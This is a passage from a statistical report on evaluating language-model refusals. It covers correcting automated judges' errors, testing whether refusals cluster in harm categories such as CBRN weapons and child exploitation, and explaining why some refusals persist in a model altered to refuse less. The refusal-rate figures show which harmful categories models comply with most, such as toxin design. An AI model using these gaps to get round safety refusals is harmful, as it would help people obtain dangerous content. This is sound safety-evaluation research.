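Here *n* is the number of responses in the test, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of compliances (106) and refusals (94) in the validation sample. For the SORRY-Bench judge, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.001344, 0.000923 and 0.000002. Dividing their sum by *J*² (0.645) gives 0.0035, and the square root of that is a standard error of 5.9 points.

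| Judge | Corrected rate | Standard error | 95% interval | Interval if the error rates were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 23% | 7.8 points | 8% to 39% | 10% to 37% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 5% | 5.9 points | 0% to 16% | 0% to 14% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 4.4 points | 7% to 25% | 8% to 24% |

The calculation for the SORRY-Bench judge gives a lower limit of −7%, which the table shows as 0%. A model that never refused would get 16 or more flags from this judge in about one test in six, so the count alone isn't enough to conclude that the model refuses anything. Lee and colleagues recommend a refinement for small samples that adds a few imaginary observations, much as the Wilson interval does. With this refinement, the interval is 9% to 41% for the phrase list and 0% to 17% for the SORRY-Bench judge.

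The delta-method formula multiplies the specificity term by (1 − *t*)² and the sensitivity term by *t*², so when refusals are rare, almost all of the validation uncertainty comes from specificity. Lee and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of validation labels between compliances and refusals to get the narrowest interval. For a judge like SORRY-Bench's that flags 16% of responses, the best split is about six compliances for every refusal. Quan and colleagues' sample had nearly equal numbers of each, which is reasonable for validating a judge but not the best for correcting a low refusal rate.

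Lee and colleagues also tested the intervals in simulations, with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Intervals from the raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. But the simulated judge had the same error rates in the test as in the validation sample, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

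### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the judge is as good at recognising the new model's refusals (sensitivity) and compliances (specificity) as it was for the models in the validation sample. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes this as a need for unbiased estimates of accuracy for the given application. The share of refusals may differ between the validation sample and the test, because the formula allows for that.

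A small difference in the judge's accuracy between the validation sample and the new model can change the corrected rate substantially. For example, if the SORRY-Bench judge's specificity were 5 points higher on the new model than in the validation sample, the corrected rate would be 10% instead of 5%.

This judge's specificity varies between models, since its false alarms must have come from only some of the 32 that Quan and colleagues tested. Applying the same correction to all 32 would give negative refusal rates for the 23 with reported rates of 6.7% or less. Ausvet's online calculator for the formula, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, displays a warning that such results are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Replacing a negative estimate with zero hides this inconsistency.

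The choice of validation sample may also have distorted the error rates. Quan and colleagues describe the sample as random and stratified across the models. But the judge flagged exactly 100 of the 200 responses, although it flagged only about 20% of responses overall, so they may have balanced the sample by the judge's own labels. If so, each unflagged response represents about four times as many responses as each flagged one. Weighting the responses accordingly lowers the judge's sensitivity to about 75% and raises its specificity to about 97%. The correction would then turn 16% into about 18% instead of 5%. They may have balanced the sample in some other way, so neither correction is safe to use for a new model without checking.

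Sensitivity and specificity must also be measured on the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions, measured how many patterns of failure the judge caught but reported a rate for individual turns of conversation, so it treats its corrected figures only as illustrations. The same problem would arise if an evaluator measured a judge's errors on single responses and used them to correct the share of prompts that a model refused in all of five attempts. *Catching One in Five* also warns that a rate near zero from a judge with low sensitivity is almost no evidence about the true rate. For example, a phrase list may find no refusals because it lacks the phrases the model uses.

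### Comparing models

Validating a judge once and applying the same error rates to every model can make a comparison worse than using the raw labels if the judge's error rates differ between the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that included only values where Gemma was less accurate.

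This is an extreme case, because the judge had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The refusal judges in Quan and colleagues' test had values between 0.53 and 0.87. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with its confidence interval, and making weaker claims if *J* is low or the difference is large. Even a small difference in *J* doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because a modest error can determine which model appears to be ahead when the two are nearly tied.

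A joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 shows how judge errors can affect a safety comparison. Each company ran its own tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test based on StrongREJECT, with 60 prohibited questions in roughly 20 variations each. An automated grader scored how harmful each response was, and the main metric was the average score of the most harmful tenth of the attempts.

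Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors caused most of this gap. The grader typically went wrong when a model declined or redirected a request in a nuanced way instead of refusing bluntly. This happened with every model but more often with the two Claude models. In one example, a landlord wanted to turn away certain groups of tenants without saying so. Sonnet 4 said it wouldn't help with discrimination, and the grader counted that as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained that they must apply equally to everyone, which the grader counted as a failure.

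The grader had a lower sensitivity for the Claude models' refusals. Suppose two models both refuse 90% of requests, and a judge with no false alarms recognises 95% of one model's refusals and 85% of the other's. The judge would report refusal rates of 85.5% and 76.5%, a false gap of 9 points. A larger test would only make this gap look more certain.

OpenAI's choice of metric probably made the problem worse, because using only the worst-scored responses picks out many of the grader's mistakes, especially for models that rarely fail. OpenAI based its conclusion on the researchers' reading rather than a corrected score, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. But the conclusion favoured a competitor, which makes it more credible. The grader also made mistakes on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they were still clearly less resistant to these attacks because they had many more real failures.

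### Reading the responses

If two people read all 100 responses and settle their disagreements, the result needs no correction for judge errors. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling and any mistakes the readers make. If they confirm 16 refusals in total, the ordinary Wilson interval of 10% to 24% applies.

To save time, evaluators may check only the 16 responses the judge flagged. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical studies often have the same limitation, because doctors usually follow up only positive results. Checking the flagged responses removes those wrongly counted as refusals but can't find refusals the judge missed. In the worked example, it would reduce the SORRY-Bench judge's count from 16 to about 4, close to the estimated true rate of 5%. It would reduce the phrase list's count from 16 to about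 13, further from the estimated true rate of 23% than the raw count.

A better plan is to read all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 13 of the 16 flagged responses are real refusals, and the evaluator also reads 28 of the 84 unflagged ones and finds 3 refusals. Each sampled response represents three unflagged ones, so the estimate is 13 + 3 × 3 = 22 refusals in 100. Sampling gives this estimate a standard error of about 4 refusals. Finding no refusals in the sample would not prove that the 84 contain none, because if they contained 8, a random sample of 28 would still miss them all about 3% of the time. The evaluator reads 44 responses instead of 100, and the reduction would be much larger in a test with thousands of responses.

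*Prediction-powered inference* uses a random sample of human labels to estimate how far off the judge's rate is, then corrects the judge's rate on the whole set by that amount. In a hypothetical test, people read 25 of the 100 responses and find 3 refusals, or 12%, while the judge flags 5 of the same 25, or 20%. The judge's rate is 8 points too high in the sample, so its 16% rate on the whole set is corrected to 8%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. With zero weight, the estimate is the human rate of 12%. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated the difference at 14.9 points.

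Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the human-labelled responses must be representative of the ones it corrects. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the share of refusals in the validation sample differs from the share in the test responses, as Lee and colleagues show, but prediction-powered inference generally doesn't. A random sample of the model's own responses to the test prompts meets the requirement.

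Arawjo, whose software applies prediction-powered inference to small evaluations, sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using only if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and that below 0.2 it is too poor to use. For the SORRY-Bench judge, the squared correlation was about 0.64 in the validation sample. If the judge had the same error rates but the true refusal rate were 5%, the squared correlation would be only about 0.22. So a judge that agrees well with people on a balanced sample may not be useful when refusals are rare.

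Human labels can be the better choice even when the judge costs nothing to run. A fixed number of human labels can be used to correct a judge or to estimate the rate directly, and Lee and colleagues compare the two. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected judge is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with an unlimited supply of responses to judge. At 95%, the range widens to between about 6% and 94%. Studies of residual refusals often involve rates near or below the lower ends of these ranges, and a set of 100 prompts falls short of the unlimited supply the ranges assume.

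If an evaluator can't read enough responses, it makes sense to report the raw and corrected rates together. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, reports the raw estimate as its main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. Including the judge's validation counts lets readers redo the correction if better estimates of the judge's error rates appear.

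## In which categories of request do refusals concentrate?

Models with ordinary safety training are most likely to refuse requests about violent crime, sexual crime and self-harm, and least likely to refuse requests for legal, medical or financial advice. Their refusal rates for requests about weapons of mass destruction vary widely across models and studies. Rates for child sexual exploitation are somewhat steadier, but not consistently among the highest.

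Refusals concentrate in a category only if the refusal rate inside it is higher than the rate outside it. A category can account for many refusals because it has many prompts. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o refused 19 of the 25 child-exploitation prompts. Those refusals were 12% of its total, but the prompts were 12.5% of the set, so its refusals weren't concentrated in that category.

### Category rates in ordinary models

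Li and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to sort their 200 prompts into 14 harm categories, with 10 to 25 prompts in each. Pooled over all 16 models, the refusal rate was about 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes such as trafficking and assault, and 91% for suicide and self-harm. It was only 47% for specialised advice, which covers law, medicine and finance. The table shows the average of the 16 models' rates, which can differ slightly from the pooled rate, and the rates for three individual models.

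| Category | Average of 16 models | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 95% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Sex-related crimes | 91% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 91% | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77% | 92% | 88% | 60% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 71% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Sexual content | 71% | 84% | 88% | 40% |
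| Specialised advice | 47% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| All 14 categories | 79% | 92% | 88% | 62% |

All 16 models had higher refusal rates for sex-related crimes and for violent crimes than for the set as a whole. Only four models did for child exploitation, and seven for indiscriminate weapons, which include CBRN weapons. Neither of these two categories was near the top of the table, which suggests that refusals do not generally concentrate on them.

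The low refusal rate for specialised advice agrees with an earlier result. Xie and colleagues found that most of the roughly 50 models they tested answered requests for legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused them. All but a few of the models refused most requests related to harassment.

### Responses missing from the rates

These category rates exclude responses that a provider's filter blocked or that the judge would not label. Few responses are missing overall, but most of them seem to come from the two categories of most interest here.

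Li and colleagues report a 50% refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on weapons prompts. They don't publish the counts behind it, but their totals imply that the model refused three prompts and complied with three, while a filter blocked the other four. Counting the blocks as refusals would raise the rate to 70%. The totals imply the same counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode.

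Filters also explain some of the low rates for child exploitation. The published rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 are 46% and 62%, the lowest and fifth-lowest of the 16 models. About 12 of the 25 prompts appear to be missing for each model, nearly all because of filter blocks. If blocks count as refusals, Grok's rate rises to 80% and Gemini's to about 70%. The average across all models becomes about 80% for child exploitation and 75% for weapons, close to the 79% for the whole set, so a user of these services would notice little difference between these two categories and the rest.

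At least 12 of the 17 responses that the judge declined to label were replies to weapons prompts. Three of these weapons replies came from Qwen3-32B in its standard mode, which refused four of the seven weapons prompts that the judge labeled. It could therefore have refused anywhere from four to seven of the ten.

The prompts in the two categories also came from different sources. All ten weapons prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which contains requests written or edited as direct instructions. Of the 25 child-exploitation prompts, 17 came from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Messages from real users may be vaguer or set in a story, which could lower the refusal rate for reasons unrelated to the subject.

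### Weapons requests and toxin design

Refusal rates for CBRN requests depend heavily on what the prompt asks for. In Quan and colleagues' toxin-design test, 20 of the 32 models refused fewer than 5% of the 631 requests, five refused more than 90%, and the other seven refused between 5% and 42%. Six of the 32 models also appear in Li and colleagues' study.

| Model | Refusal of weapons prompts (10 or fewer) | Refusal of toxin-design prompts (631) |
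|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% (38% with reasoning) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4o refused every weapons prompt but only 0.3% of the toxin requests, while Opus 4.6 refused all of the toxin requests but only half of the labelled weapons prompts. The weapons rates are very uncertain because each comes from at most ten prompts, but a gap between 100% and 0.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

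The toxin requests describe a protein's function in technical language and don't ask for a weapon. Their targets include spider, snail and snake venoms as well as bacterial toxins, and not all of these would make a plausible weapon, so some of the compliance may be less alarming than it looks. But a single "CBRN refusal rate" for GPT-4o could be almost any figure, depending on the balance between the two kinds of prompt.

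### Tests with the same task in every category

In most prompt sets, the categories differ in what the user wants done as well as in subject. For example, a fraud prompt may ask for an email, while a weapons prompt asks for instructions. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) removed this difference by giving 18 models the same harmless task every time, which was to describe an image containing a written request. The harmful requests covered 12 categories, with 100 requests in each.

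Requests about child exploitation and self-harm drew the most refusals in nearly every family of models. Weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes also raised the refusal rate, but by less. In the GPT-5 family, the refusal rate was 7% for child exploitation, 25% for self-harm, and close to zero for privacy and intellectual property.

These GPT-5 figures may be the closest thing to a count of refusals by category for a model that refuses very little. The paper attributes them to the whole GPT-5 family, but they fit the largest model, GPT-5 itself, much better. The family's three models refused 9.5% of the images on average, so the 7% rate for child exploitation would be below average. GPT-5 alone refused only 2.8%, or about 34 of its 1,200 images. If the figures are for GPT-5 alone, self-harm accounts for 25 of those refusals and child exploitation for 7, which leaves about two for the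 other ten categories, including weapons.

Two things limit what this result shows. Describing an image is a different task from carrying out the request written in it, so most of the refusals were unnecessary. Ren and colleagues also define refusal broadly, counting responses that describe the image but add a warning. By their count, GPT-5 responded this way to 2.2% of the images, so it withheld the description altogether for only about 0.6%. The refusals are therefore concentrated mainly in the subjects that led GPT-5 to add a warning.

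Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, reports results by category for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect wording, and Gemma responded to each of them eight times. Gemma complied at least once for 37% of requests about sexual content, 52% of those about violence and weapons, and 69% of those about fraud and other non-violent crime. Karne left out the most sensitive categories because the rewriting model had refused to handle them, so the results provide little evidence about the most explicit requests.

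### Are refusals firmer for sexual content than for weapons?

The evidence suggests that models refuse sexual or child-related requests somewhat more often than CBRN requests, with some exceptions. Li and colleagues found that every model refused at least 81% of requests about sex-related crimes, while refusal rates for weapons ranged from 38% to 100%. Ren and colleagues found more refusals for child exploitation than for weapons, and Gemma refused sexual content more consistently than violence and weapons. Most models refused almost no toxin requests, which also fits this pattern.

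Most of the exceptions come from differences between kinds of sexual request. In Li and colleagues' test, sex-related crimes had one of the highest refusal rates, but sexual content, a separate category that covers erotica, had one of the lowest. Child exploitation was in between, and GPT-4o refused requests about it less often than requests about weapons. Among ordinary models, high refusal rates are most consistent for sexual violence, and the evidence on child exploitation is mixed.

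These figures all come from models that refuse at least half of a mixed set of harmful requests. Even the least restrictive models in Li and colleagues' category results refused more than 60% of the prompts they were scored on. Xie and colleagues found Mistral's models unusually compliant. Li and colleagues collected responses from an early version of Mistral 7B but left the model out of their published category table.

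Results from the four Qwen configurations, which refused between 62% and 68% of the prompts, hint at what happens as refusals become rarer. On average, these configurations refused about 87% of requests about violent crimes and 86% about sex-related crimes, but only 61% about child exploitation and 58% about weapons. So the remaining refusals were not especially concentrated on the two subjects in the claim. These results are weak evidence about a model that refuses 16% of prompts, particularly one altered to refuse less. An evaluator who wants to know which requests such a model still refuses needs to count its refusals by category.

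### Testing whether refusals cluster

In the running example, the model refused 8 of the 10 explicit prompts and 8 of the other 90. If those 16 refusals had been distributed at random among the 100 prompts, an average of 1.6 would have been for explicit prompts.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Let *N* be the number of prompts, *K* the number in the category and *n* the number of refusals. The probability that exactly *k* refusals fall in the category is

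P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the ways to place *k* refusals inside the category and the rest outside it, and the bottom counts all the ways to place the refusals. Adding the probabilities for 8, 9 and 10 gives 0.0000026, or about 3 in a million. This calculation is the same as a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

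The table shows the result for other counts, with the total kept at 16 refusals. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval for the refusal rate within each category.

| Refusals among the 10 explicit prompts | Chance of at least this many | Interval for the category's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 11% to 60% |
| 4 | 5% | 17% to 69% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 24% to 76% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 31% to 83% |
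| 8 | 0.0003% | 49% to 94% |

With 8 refusals, chance is an extremely poor explanation for the cluster, but the refusal rate on explicit prompts could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. These results are compatible because the test only checks whether the rate is higher inside the category than outside. The other 90 prompts have a refusal rate of 8.9%, with an interval of 5% to 17%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for explicit prompts. Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine the two intervals, puts the difference between the rates at 39 to 86 percentage points.

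A small *p*-value rules out only a random scatter of refusals. It doesn't show that explicitness caused the cluster, because the ten prompts may differ from the rest in other ways, such as length or source.

### When the test misleads

The hypergeometric test treats every prompt as separate evidence, so related prompts can make a cluster look much more convincing than it is. Suppose again that the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and that the model always treats the five wordings alike. The ten explicit prompts are then two requests. If the model refuses three of the 20 requests, the chance that both explicit ones are among them is 3 in 190, or 1.6%. That is still suggestive, but it is about 6,000 times the probability for 100 unrelated prompts.

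The same problem affects averages over many models. Li and colleagues tested all 16 models on the same ten weapons prompts, so the 71% average would still depend on those ten prompts if they added more models. Several of the models are also closely related, and some are the same model in two modes. All 16 refused prompts about sex-related crimes more often than prompts overall, but because the models overlap, this is weaker evidence than 16 separate tests would be.

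If an evaluator assigns categories after reading the responses, random refusals can also appear to cluster, because the evaluator may start to see the refused prompts as the explicit ones. If the label "explicit" requires judgement, people who haven't seen the responses should apply it.

Judge errors can hide a cluster of refusals or create a false one. Mistaken refusal labels spread evenly across the prompts make a real cluster look weaker, because they add refusals outside the category. But if a judge tends to label responses about weapons or children as refusals because of the subject, the results will show a cluster that isn't there. A person should read all the responses in a small category, since one wrong label among ten prompts changes the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

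### Searching through many categories

A cluster of refusals in one category is less surprising if the evaluator has checked many categories. Suppose the 100 prompts are divided into 20 categories of five, and 3 of the model's 16 refusals fall in one of them. The refusal rate in that category is 60%, almost four times the overall rate. If refusals were spread at random, the chance of at least 3 falling there would be 2.8%, which would be below the usual 5% significance threshold if it were the only category tested.

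Three or more refusals could have landed in any of the 20 categories. If the refusals fell at random, an average of 0.56 categories would contain that many, and the chance of at least one such category is about 47%. An evaluator who reports only the most striking category would therefore have a cluster to report about half the time, even if the refusals fell at random.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. Four refusals in five would meet it, since the chance of that is 0.0021, but three would not. The correction isn't needed if the evaluator chose one category before the test and examined only that one.

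The cluster in the running example would survive this correction, because 20 times 3 in a million is still tiny. But the ten explicit prompts combine two subjects, CBRN weapons and minor-adjacent content. If the evaluator had picked that pair after seeing the results, the correction should cover all 190 possible pairs of 20 categories. The corrected value is about 0.0005, which is still convincing. If the evaluator could combine any number of categories, there would be more than a million possible groupings, and the cluster would not be significant after correcting for all of them.

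Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode refused 89% of sex-related crime prompts, compared with 62% of the whole set. Judging by the published percentages, it refused 16 of the 18 prompts in that category. If its refusals were spread at random across the set, the hypergeometric chance of a count at least this high would be about 0.9%. But with 14 categories to look through, at least one result as extreme would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight, so this model's result alone isn't firm evidence that refusals concentrate in that category.

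Karne's comparison of sexual content with fraud is much stronger. Gemma answered about 17 of 46 requests about sexual content and 83 of 121 about fraud and other non-violent crime, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0002. These were the lowest and highest of eight categories, so the correction for multiple comparisons should cover all 28 pairs, which raises the value to about 0.005. When sexual content is compared with the violence and weapons category, the *p*-value is 0.09 even before correction. Karne's results therefore show that refusals vary by category, but only weakly support the claim that sexual content is refused more firmly than violence and weapons.

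### How many prompts a category needs

Ten prompts in a category can reveal a very large difference from the rest of the set, but they are too few to compare two sensitive categories with each other. Suppose the ten explicit prompts consist of five on minor-adjacent content, all refused, and five on CBRN weapons, three of them refused. The refusal rates are 100% and 60%, but their intervals are 57–100% and 23–88%. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.44, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

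An evaluator would need about 82 prompts in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between refusal rates of 80% and 60%. Measuring a single rate near 80% to within 10 points would take about 62 prompts. Ren and colleagues' 100 prompts per category are enough for either purpose, but SORRY-Bench's ten per category are too few for both.

An evaluator mainly interested in CBRN and minor-adjacent requests should therefore write more prompts on those subjects instead of enlarging every category in proportion. If explicit prompts stay at a tenth of the set, as in the running example, getting 82 of them would take 820 prompts in total. Adding 72 explicit prompts to the original 100 would also give 82, with a total of only 172. The larger share of explicit prompts would raise the overall refusal rate, so the evaluator would have to report the categories separately or reweight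 them.

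## Why do some refusals persist when most have gone?

Even when a model's tendency to refuse weakens equally for every request, it can continue to refuse the most explicit ones because that tendency was stronger for them to begin with. Heavier training on those subjects, category-specific signals inside the model or openly stated harmful intent could explain the stronger starting tendency. Gaps in the model's knowledge, provider filters and judge errors can also produce a cluster of apparent refusals.

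### A uniform fall

Suppose each prompt has a refusal score, and the model refuses every prompt that scores above 0. Within each group of prompts, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the original model, ten explicit prompts have a mean score of 3 and ninety others have a mean of 0.6.

The share of a group that the model refuses is Φ(μ), where μ is the group's mean score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The original model therefore refuses

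10 × Φ(3) + 90 × Φ(0.6) = 10.0 + 65.3 = 75.3

prompts. If some change to the model lowers every score by 2, it refuses

10 × Φ(1) + 90 × Φ(−1.4) = 8.4 + 7.3 = 15.7

The result is close to the running example, with about 16 refusals, roughly half of them among the ten explicit prompts.

| Fall in every score | Explicit prompts refused (of 10) | Others refused (of 90) | Total | Explicit share of refusals |
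|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 | 13% |
| 1 | 9.8 | 31.0 | 40.8 | 24% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 54% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 87% |

The explicit prompts score 2.4 higher than the other group at every stage, so both groups' scores have fallen by the same amount. The gap is hard to see in the original model's refusal rates, which are 100% for the explicit prompts and 73% for the others. Once the scores have fallen by 2, the rates are 84% and 8%.

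Findings by Joad and colleagues fit the idea of a single scale. They found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different patterns of activity inside a model, but strengthening any of these patterns had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together.

Scores also seem fairly stable when a prompt is repeated. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used prompts from outside the harmful sets that six commercial models had refused once, and put each prompt to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts then drew a mixture of refusals and answers. That share rises, however, to between 22% and 35% under a more permissive rule for responses on which the judges disagreed.

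### Testing for a uniform fall

If the threshold model is right, the mean score should have fallen by the same amount in every category. An evaluator can check this by converting each category's refusal rates back into mean scores with the inverse of Φ. If the mean score fell by 0.5 for weapons requests but by 2 for fraud requests, a uniform fall cannot explain why the weapons refusals persisted.

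Ten prompts are too few for this check. If the original model refuses all ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 72% to 100%, so the mean score could be 0.6 or anything higher. More prompts would help, but if a model refuses every prompt in a category, its refusal rate still gives little indication of how firmly it refuses. Testing several versions of the model, with overall refusal rates between those of the original and final versions, would show when the refusal rate in each category starts to fall.

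Li and colleagues' category rates allow a rough version of the check across models. The table compares the average of all 16 models with that of the four Qwen configurations, which refused less. The last column shows the refusal rate that would remain if the 16-model average fell by 2.

| Category | Average of 16 models | Average of four Qwen configurations | Difference in score | Rate after a uniform fall of 2 |
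|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 95% | 87% | 0.5 | 36% |
| Sex-related crimes | 91% | 86% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77% | 61% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 71% | 58% | 0.4 | 7% |

The differences in score are similar, as the threshold model predicts. This is weak support because the categories are small and the comparison is between different models, not versions of one model.

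In the last column, a uniform fall of 2 would leave an overall refusal rate of about 15%, with the remaining refusals concentrated on violent and sex-related crimes. The rates for weapons and children would be below this overall rate, contrary to the claim that the remaining refusals concern these subjects. The threshold model can still produce the claimed pattern if the most explicit requests start well above the average for their category. Li and colleagues' averages can't show whether they do, because each category mixes blunt requests with milder ones.

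### Heavier training and stricter policy

Developers could create these differences by training harder on the subjects that worry them most. They might include more of these requests in the training data, penalise harmful answers more heavily, or test and retrain until the model stops giving them. This extra training could raise the starting scores for these requests, so the model still refuses them after all scores fall by the same amount. Or it could make the refusals harder to weaken, perhaps because the model has learned several independent cues for the same subject, so their scores would fall less than others.

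Published policies single out some subjects. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers current models including Gemini 4 Argon, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as severe harms. Customers can't switch off the built-in protections against these. They can choose how much to block for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and a broader class of dangerous content. The division shows which harms Google treats as non-negotiable, but not how much refusal training the model received on each.

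GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that developers across the industry also have rigorous frameworks for catastrophic risks, with restricted access, rewards for finding flaws and continuous adversarial testing. They treat extremism less consistently. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a test scenario, but neither company defines the term in those documents. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

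If this emphasis determines which refusals persist, they should follow the policies closely. For a model whose developer ranks serious cyberattacks with weapons, refusals should persist about equally in both categories. Refusals of requests for extremist propaganda should persist less. If the remaining refusals involved only CBRN weapons and children, they would be harder to explain by policy alone.

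In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reports a pilot test of 27 models on 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Chemical weapons are a central concern of developers' policies, so a strict policy on a subject evidently doesn't guarantee that models refuse every request within it.

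Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusal training "beyond the most recognisable threats". This suggests a narrower version of the training explanation, in which models learn to refuse standard examples of a dangerous subject but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Models would then keep refusing the most explicit requests in a test set because those most closely resemble the training examples. The pilot is too small to establish this. Its nearly 2,500 responses covered 27 models and 26 kinds of misuse, so each model received only three or four prompts of each kind, and one oddly worded prompt could change the result for that kind.

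A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different numbers of refusal examples for one subject, weaken refusals equally in all of them, and compare which refusals remain. Comparing existing models from different developers is easier but less informative, because those models also differ in size, pretraining data and style. It would help if developers published the number of refusal examples for each subject.

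### Separate signals for different harms

A model might also represent different kinds of harm separately, so a change that weakens refusals for one kind could leave refusals for another mostly intact. In the threshold model, scores would then fall more for some kinds of harm than for others.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as violence or caution. The researchers selected seven categories of harm in which the models refused more than 80% of requests, and looked for the features that contributed most to refusal in each.

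They found that seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were common to all seven harm categories, and that these had the largest effect on whether the model refused. Other features were specific to certain categories, and seemed to detect the kind of harm a request involved and activate the shared features. On this account, different kinds of harmful request lead to refusal through the same final stage.

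In both models, the selected features explained refusals least well for adult content and child abuse. This is the closest the study comes to supporting the claim about explicit requests, since it suggests that refusals in these categories depend partly on something else in the model. Yeo and colleagues give the "extreme nature" of the requests as a likely reason, but they don't test it.

The search method could also be responsible. The researchers considered only features that already resembled a general refusal signal, and they acknowledge that this may miss others. They also measured success with a classifier for harmful responses. If a model stopped refusing but wrote something useless, the classifier would detect no harm, and the result would look the same as a refusal that the features had failed to explain.

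Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the category-specific part more directly in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 11 categories of harm. For each category, they compared each model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on closely matched harmless ones. They then subtracted the part common to harmful requests across categories, which left a signal specific to that category.

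Some of these signals encoded harmfulness as well as topic. The harmfulness component was strongest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence. It was smaller but still positive for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or absent for the other categories. The order of the categories was nearly the same across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

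The effect of these signals on refusal was less consistent between models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The adult-content signal produced the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but came fifth in Llama. In Qwen, the hate signal raised the rate at which the model judged harmless requests harmful by 61 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1% of cases. The illegal-activity signal raised that rate by only 5 points but caused refusals in 7% of cases. A signal can therefore strongly affect whether a model judges a request harmful without making the model much more likely to refuse. Park and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase list, so some of the variation between models may come from how they word refusals.

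Both studies took their categories from the CatQA prompt set, which has no separate category for CBRN weapons. It places weapons under illegal activity and physical harm, alongside subjects such as theft and self-harm. The results therefore provide some evidence of separate signals for sexual content, weaker evidence for child abuse, and almost none for CBRN weapons.

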